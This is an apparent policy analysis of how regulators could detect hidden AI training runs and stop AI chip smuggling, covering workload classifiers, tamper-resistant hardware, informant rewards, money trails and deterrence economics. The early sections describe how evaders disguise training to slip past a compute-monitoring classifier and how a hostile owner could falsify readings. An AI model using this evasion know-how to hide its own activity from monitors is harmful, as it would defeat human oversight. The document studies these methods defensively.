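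In the hardest test, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier, and some attacks escaped it up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on other attacks of this type, it caught between 43% and 87% of the attacks left out of its training. A regulator would therefore have to keep the classifier secret and continue updating it.

The experiments were also small. They used about 117 GPU-hours, which a farm of 1,000 chips would use in seven minutes, and no machine had more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari invented both the disguises and the defence, so a determined company might find a disguise they missed. They have published their code and invited others to try.

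Hidden training should be rare in a data centre licensed only for inference, so false alarms are a bigger problem than the 98.2% figure suggests, as they are in the search for hidden farms. The classifier caught 98.9% of training but also wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If one job in a hundred were hidden training, only about a quarter of the flagged jobs would be hidden training. Watching a job for days instead of seconds would remove some errors, but not those caused by a permitted job that always looks like training.

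Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training by diluting it with ordinary requests takes too much computing capacity at the largest scale. Suppose an evader handles 20 batches of ordinary requests for each training batch of the same size. A training batch takes three times as much work as an ordinary one, so training gets 3/23 of the machine's work, or 13%, and takes nearly eight times as long. A secret laboratory would lose most of its capacity this way, but a company with a popular chatbot may lose much less, because it has to answer those requests anyway.

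Finally, most training is lawful, and the classifier doesn't identify the model, its purpose or the size of the whole run. A regulator would still need to know who the customer is and add up that customer's work across providers.

### Friendly and hostile owners

The evidence for all these methods is much better when the owner of the chips wants them to work.

| Method | Owner cooperates | Owner is hostile |
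|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Possible now | Works if inspectors can enter at short notice and test machines |
| Signal delay | Prototypes run on H100s | Needs a key that the owner can't extract |
| Activity data | Works in small tests | Needs readings that the owner can't alter |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to equipment | Inspectors have to guard the links |

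Cloud computing is a promising middle case because the provider controls the machines. A tenant who disguises a training run controls only its own programs and can't falsify the power readings, so the provider could use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's today, alongside its identity checks.

An owner who controls all the software can report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require hardware that protects the measurements, signs them before they leave the machine and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one design, a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The paper estimated that a version could be ready in less than two years. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari still considered it an open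 question whether anyone could build the hardware they need.

Slowing the links between groups of chips avoids much of this difficulty. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge volume of data that groups exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would not have to read the owner's code or trust the owner's software, but they would need regular access to the building, which a state with a secret farm will refuse.

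### The chips already sold

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and hardly any were built with a tamper-resistant way to prove their location. Prototype location checks run on H100s, so cooperative owners of some older chips could add one with a software update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests attaching a second processor to existing chips, but someone would have to visit every machine.

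The Chip Security Act would cover some of this stock. Huizenga's text applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an old server could come under the rules when its owner lawfully resells it. The rules wouldn't apply to a server that stays in its rack, and a smuggler wouldn't declare the sale.

If nearly every honest owner joined anyway, investigators could treat the chips that never responded as suspect, but there would be many of them. If 5% of the 20.2 million chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, that would be about a million chips, more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled by the end of 2025. Investigators would have to start with large groups of unresponsive chips that went to the same buyer.

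Old, untracked chips would take a long time to become useless. Servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, tripled in price in China in 2026. If today's chips stay useful as long, an untracked B300 sold in 2026 could still be worth hiding in 2032.

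## Informants, money trails and penalties

Even if a chip can't report its location, people ordered it, paid for it, packed it and signed for it on delivery. They can talk to investigators, and they leave bank, customs and tax records.

### Informants and undercover buyers

The clearest example of an informant in a chip case is Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who ordered 2,400 chips from Lenovo. He pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he also agreed to cooperate in the hope of a shorter sentence. Smugglers in his position can identify suppliers, customers and earlier shipments that nobody noticed. But they usually talk after most of the chips are gone, and they have a reason to exaggerate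 what other people did.

A reward could bring in information earlier, for example from a warehouse worker who notices something while the chips are still on the premises. BIS has no reward programme of its own. In July 2025 a Senate panel asked the Commerce Department to outline one (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). A bill to create one passed a House committee in April 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate unanimously passed its own version in May (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The legislation was still pending in the House on 11 June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), which comes from a law firm with an interest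 in such cases.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let BIS pay an informant 10 to 30% of the fine it collects. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because much of the trade passes through Southeast Asia. An informant could report anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS may ask for a name before it pays. To receive a reward, the informant must submit the information under penalty of perjury. An employer who retaliates would owe the informant reinstatement and double back pay.

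The model for paying informants is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial-markets regulator, which has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) infers that these informants helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, another think tank, puts the total at over $6 billion. Both estimates exceed the amount paid in rewards.

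Awards to informants may work less well against smugglers than in financial regulation, where the companies fined often have money. Hsu's company had "virtually no assets or resources", a prosecutor told reporters, according to KEDT (2025). Under the Senate's text, the programme is supposed to encourage tips that lead to forfeitures as well as fines, but the clause on awards mentions only fines. A tip that led agents to $50 million worth of chips owned by an empty shell company could therefore earn the informant nothing. Paying informants a share of the value of the seized chips would fix this.

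CNAS also wants Congress to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. This would help if BIS had no time to pursue a good tip. But it would not make a shell company any more able to pay the penalty, and a company could use such a suit to harass a competitor.

Agents can also pose as buyers. It is unclear whether they have done this in a chip case, but researchers have similarly bought access from relays and tested what they received. A purchase shows whether a dealer has the goods, and it may lead to his supplier. This works at the resale stage, when most smuggled chips are already in China, where American agents have no powers and the sale is legal. It would be more useful in Malaysia or Singapore, with help from the local police. Agents also have to avoid talking a dealer into a crime he would not otherwise have committed.

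### Payments, customs declarations and tax

Hsu's company received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. The money funded the chip purchases, so it must have arrived before at least some of the chips were shipped. A bank that asked why a company with no assets was suddenly receiving millions could have helped to stop those shipments.

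The indictment of Greg Lui, owner of the Californian computer company EarthMade, alleges that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). This is an odder pattern, because shipping companies normally get paid to move goods and do not buy them. Any report a bank made at the time did not stop the payments, and Lui was not arrested until 1 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

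It is unknown whether any bank reported either company, because American banks must keep their reports of suspicious payments confidential. The payments are good evidence for a prosecution, but it is less clear that they have ever started one. Banks see who pays whom but usually not what is being shipped, and many honest electronics dealers receive money from Hong Kong and Malaysia.

Customs officers have the last chance to stop chips before they leave a country. In the Taiwanese case they stopped 56 of the 130 servers. But they mostly see paperwork, and smugglers lie on it. Dennis (2026) writes in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that Hsu's shipments went out as "adapter modules", and CNAS cites dealers who relabelled theirs as tea or toys. Opening more boxes would help, but it would also delay other people's shipments.

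Tax records usually come too late to stop a shipment, but they can expose a sham business. The closest example is from Sweden, where the tax agency found concealed cryptomining in 18 data centres. A tax office could likewise ask why a supposed cloud company had bought $100 million of servers and earned almost no rental income.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests combining many such records, as banks and police do to fight money laundering. Its examples are company registers, procurement notices, trade data, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. The author got these examples from a chatbot and calls the idea "still very raw". The principle is reasonable, because a new company, a large order and a payment from an unrelated shipper are each fairly ordinary but much less ordinary together.

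### Cooperation by sellers

A manufacturer can act earlier than anyone else, by refusing an order before any chip moves. It can also inspect the customer later. Epoch AI describes a $120 million order from a broker who called himself William, which was so large that Nvidia's staff had to make an on-site inspection. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips in the order as diverted, so the inspection failed if that count is right.

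Sometimes a seller learns of a violation from outsiders. TechInsights, a research firm, took apart a Huawei AI chip and found that TSMC appeared to have made it. TSMC then told the American authorities, but by then millions of chips had gone to China, according to Lawfare.

Sellers have often risked little by asking customers few questions. Lawfare points out that criminal penalties require a wilful violation, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones without evidence that the company knew. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports that the company announced larger compliance programmes on 30 November, in the week of Jensen Huang's testimony.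 The November BIS rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Sellers who skip this now take a legal risk, which will probably do more than a voluntary programme to make them check.

### Who follows up the leads

Investigators have to follow up the leads that all these methods produce. Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that its enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler 2026). The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials stationed abroad, and chips are only part of its work. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres 2026) puts the whole bureau's 2026 budget at $235 million.

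For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for the enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that the request for the whole bureau was for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. Even with such a plan, more than doubling the enforcement unit in a year would be difficult because new agents need training before they can contribute much.

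The reward bill could worsen the staff shortage at first. BIS would have to assess each report within 60 days and investigate every credible one, and it would pay the initial costs from its existing budget. It therefore needs new staff in place when the rewards begin.

### When smuggling stops paying

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated an offender as someone who compares the expected benefit of a crime with what he could get by spending his time and money elsewhere. The expected benefit is

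p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the crime, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the offender places on a given income. Raising either p or f makes crime less attractive. If the offender cares only about average income, doubling the fine deters him as much as doubling the chance that he has to pay it. Investigators are expensive and a fine costs the state little, so Becker's theory favours heavy fines, as long as offenders can pay them.

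For a smuggler who cares only about average income, suppose he pays K for his chips, sells them for R if they arrive, and loses the whole shipment and pays a fine F if agents stop it. His expected profit is (1 − p) × R − K − p × F, which reaches zero when

p = (R − K) ÷ (R + F)

The two brokers' deals for which Epoch AI lists both prices give these break-even points:

| Deal | No fine | $100 million fine |
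|---|---|---|
| Bought for $50 million, sold for $103 million | 51% | 26% |
| Bought for $180 million, sold for $230 million | 22% | 15% |

Without a fine, agents would have to stop about half of all shipments to make the first deal unprofitable, but only a little over a fifth to do the same for the second. The fine makes less difference to the second deal because the smuggler already risks losing $180 million worth of chips.

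In the Florida case, agents stopped two of four shipments, according to Fortune (2025). That is almost exactly the break-even rate for the first deal, but it comes from a ring that agents caught, so it can't tell us how often shipments are stopped across the whole trade.

If investigators discover the smuggling only after the sale, the smuggler keeps the $53 million markup and loses only the fine. A $100 million fine would then make the first deal unprofitable only if the chance of discovery were above 53%, about twice the rate needed when agents stop the shipment. Epoch AI's median guess is that 25% of smuggling becomes public. At that rate, the expected fine is $25 million and the smuggler still comes out $28 million ahead on average.

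FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hsu's company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. If a court takes the gain to be the markup, the maximum fine deters smuggling that is discovered late only when the chance of discovery is above 50%, whatever the deal's size. The fine is no deterrent if the company has no money left by then.

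The formula also treats the smuggler as one person who takes all the profit and bears all the losses. In fact, a front company, a freight agent and several brokers share the markup, and each considers only his own share and risk. If the Chinese customer pays in advance, as Hsu's backers seem to have done, a seizure may cost the customer far more than the smuggler. Prison then matters more to the smuggler than the lost chips. It is hard to put a dollar value on a prison term, but a broker who earns $5,000 on a server should decide that even a small chance of several years in prison is not worth it, if he thinks the risk applies to him.

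### Penalties so far

Each defendant in the Florida case faces up to 20 years in prison for evading export controls, 10 for smuggling and 20 for each count of money laundering. The prosecutor said Hsu's conviction was the first in an AI chip diversion case. A judge was due to sentence him in February 2026, but it is unclear what sentence he received.

Dennis counts eleven people charged in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026, and about $974 million in diverted chips and servers. The dollar total is based on accusations rather than punishments, and it combines servers that allegedly reached China, chips that smugglers only tried to export, and wire payments in the Florida case.

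The large fines have come from cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Kessler says BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. His three main examples are $252 million from Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million from Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million in a case involving Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software.

This weakens Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim to Congress in April that more agents would pay for themselves, reported in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 penalties were more than twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but rich companies that want to keep trading will pay a settlement, while a shell company in Texas or Johor often can't. If Congress judges the new agents by the fines they bring in, they will have a reason to investigate equipment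 makers instead of smugglers. The better argument for hiring them is that they would stop more chips from being smuggled.

### Would more enforcement shrink the trade?

In theory, more enforcement raises smugglers' expected losses, so they charge more or give up, and customers buy fewer chips. There are several reasons to doubt that the effect is this simple.

Smugglers can change routes. In the known cases they have already used Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, and BIS evidently expects them to find others, because its November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the five that need licences. But smugglers presumably started with the cheapest and safest routes, so the alternatives should be more expensive or riskier. Research on ordinary crime is mildly encouraging. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime prevention.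 They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations, and about as often found that nearby crime had fallen too. Local crime is only a loose analogy for smuggling, though, because smugglers can reroute a container by email.

New sellers can also replace those who go to prison. This is a strong objection to arresting small brokers, since forty or fifty of them were waiting outside one Shenzhen hotel. It is a much weaker objection to arresting the few people who can get thousands of servers out of a manufacturer. If the allegations are true, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's list, and very few people could take over that business in a month.

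China tolerates the resale, and an American prison sentence is little threat to a broker who never leaves the country. Prosecutors have charged four people in the Supermicro case since March, and two of them, Chang and Shao, are fugitives. But the chips have to pass through places that do prosecute. Taiwan has charged nine people, and Singapore arrested three over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. Agents can also seize a shipment without catching its owner.

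The objection about price is the hardest to answer because some customers will pay almost anything. With no fine, the break-even rate, meaning the share of shipments that must be stopped to wipe out the profit, depends only on the markup. In late 2025, when a B300 server cost about 10% more in China than in America, the break-even rate was 9%. At the asking prices of October 2026, it was 78%. Enforcement that makes chips scarce therefore also makes smuggling more profitable for those still willing to try.

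Fewer chips can still arrive even when the smuggling trade grows. Suppose a server costs $500,000 and smugglers compete until they just break even. If agents seize 20% of shipments, the price in China is $625,000, and if they seize 50%, it is $1 million. Suppose also that this 60% price rise cuts purchases only from 100 servers to 79. Smugglers then have to send 158 servers instead of 125. Seizures rise from 25 servers to 79 and customers' spending rises from $62.5 million to $79 million, but China gets about a fifth fewer servers.

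Enforcement probably reduces the supply of smuggled compute, though by much less than a rise in seizures would suggest. It will have the least effect on a weapons laboratory that wants only a few chips and can pay the higher price. A well-placed informant is more useful against that kind of customer than a general increase in the risks smugglers face.

### What enforcement costs everyone else

Lawful buyers face delays and paperwork, and the burden is uneven. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that wants advanced chips in Malaysia needs a licence, while an American competitor there can avoid needing one by meeting reporting requirements. This may be a sensible way to direct inspectors towards risk, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage unrelated to their honesty.

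The loss of privacy falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. A Chinese-American computer dealer with relatives in Hong Kong and customers in Malaysia may look like a smuggler to a bank. He won't learn that the bank has reported him, so he can't explain. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent, and a careless search for chip smugglers could repeat the mistake. Investigators should need specific evidence, such as false shipping papers or a customer with nowhere to put the servers, rather than just a connection to China. A database like the one in *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* would need similar limits, and its contents would also interest competitors of the companies it covers.

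BIS has threatened import restrictions against states that tolerate evasion. Smaller countries have the least say in such measures, which could hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI chips. Officials in Washington may also struggle to tell a customs service with too few staff from one that takes bribes. It would be fairer to start by sending some of the 40 extra overseas officials to help the understaffed service, where they might also detect some evasion.
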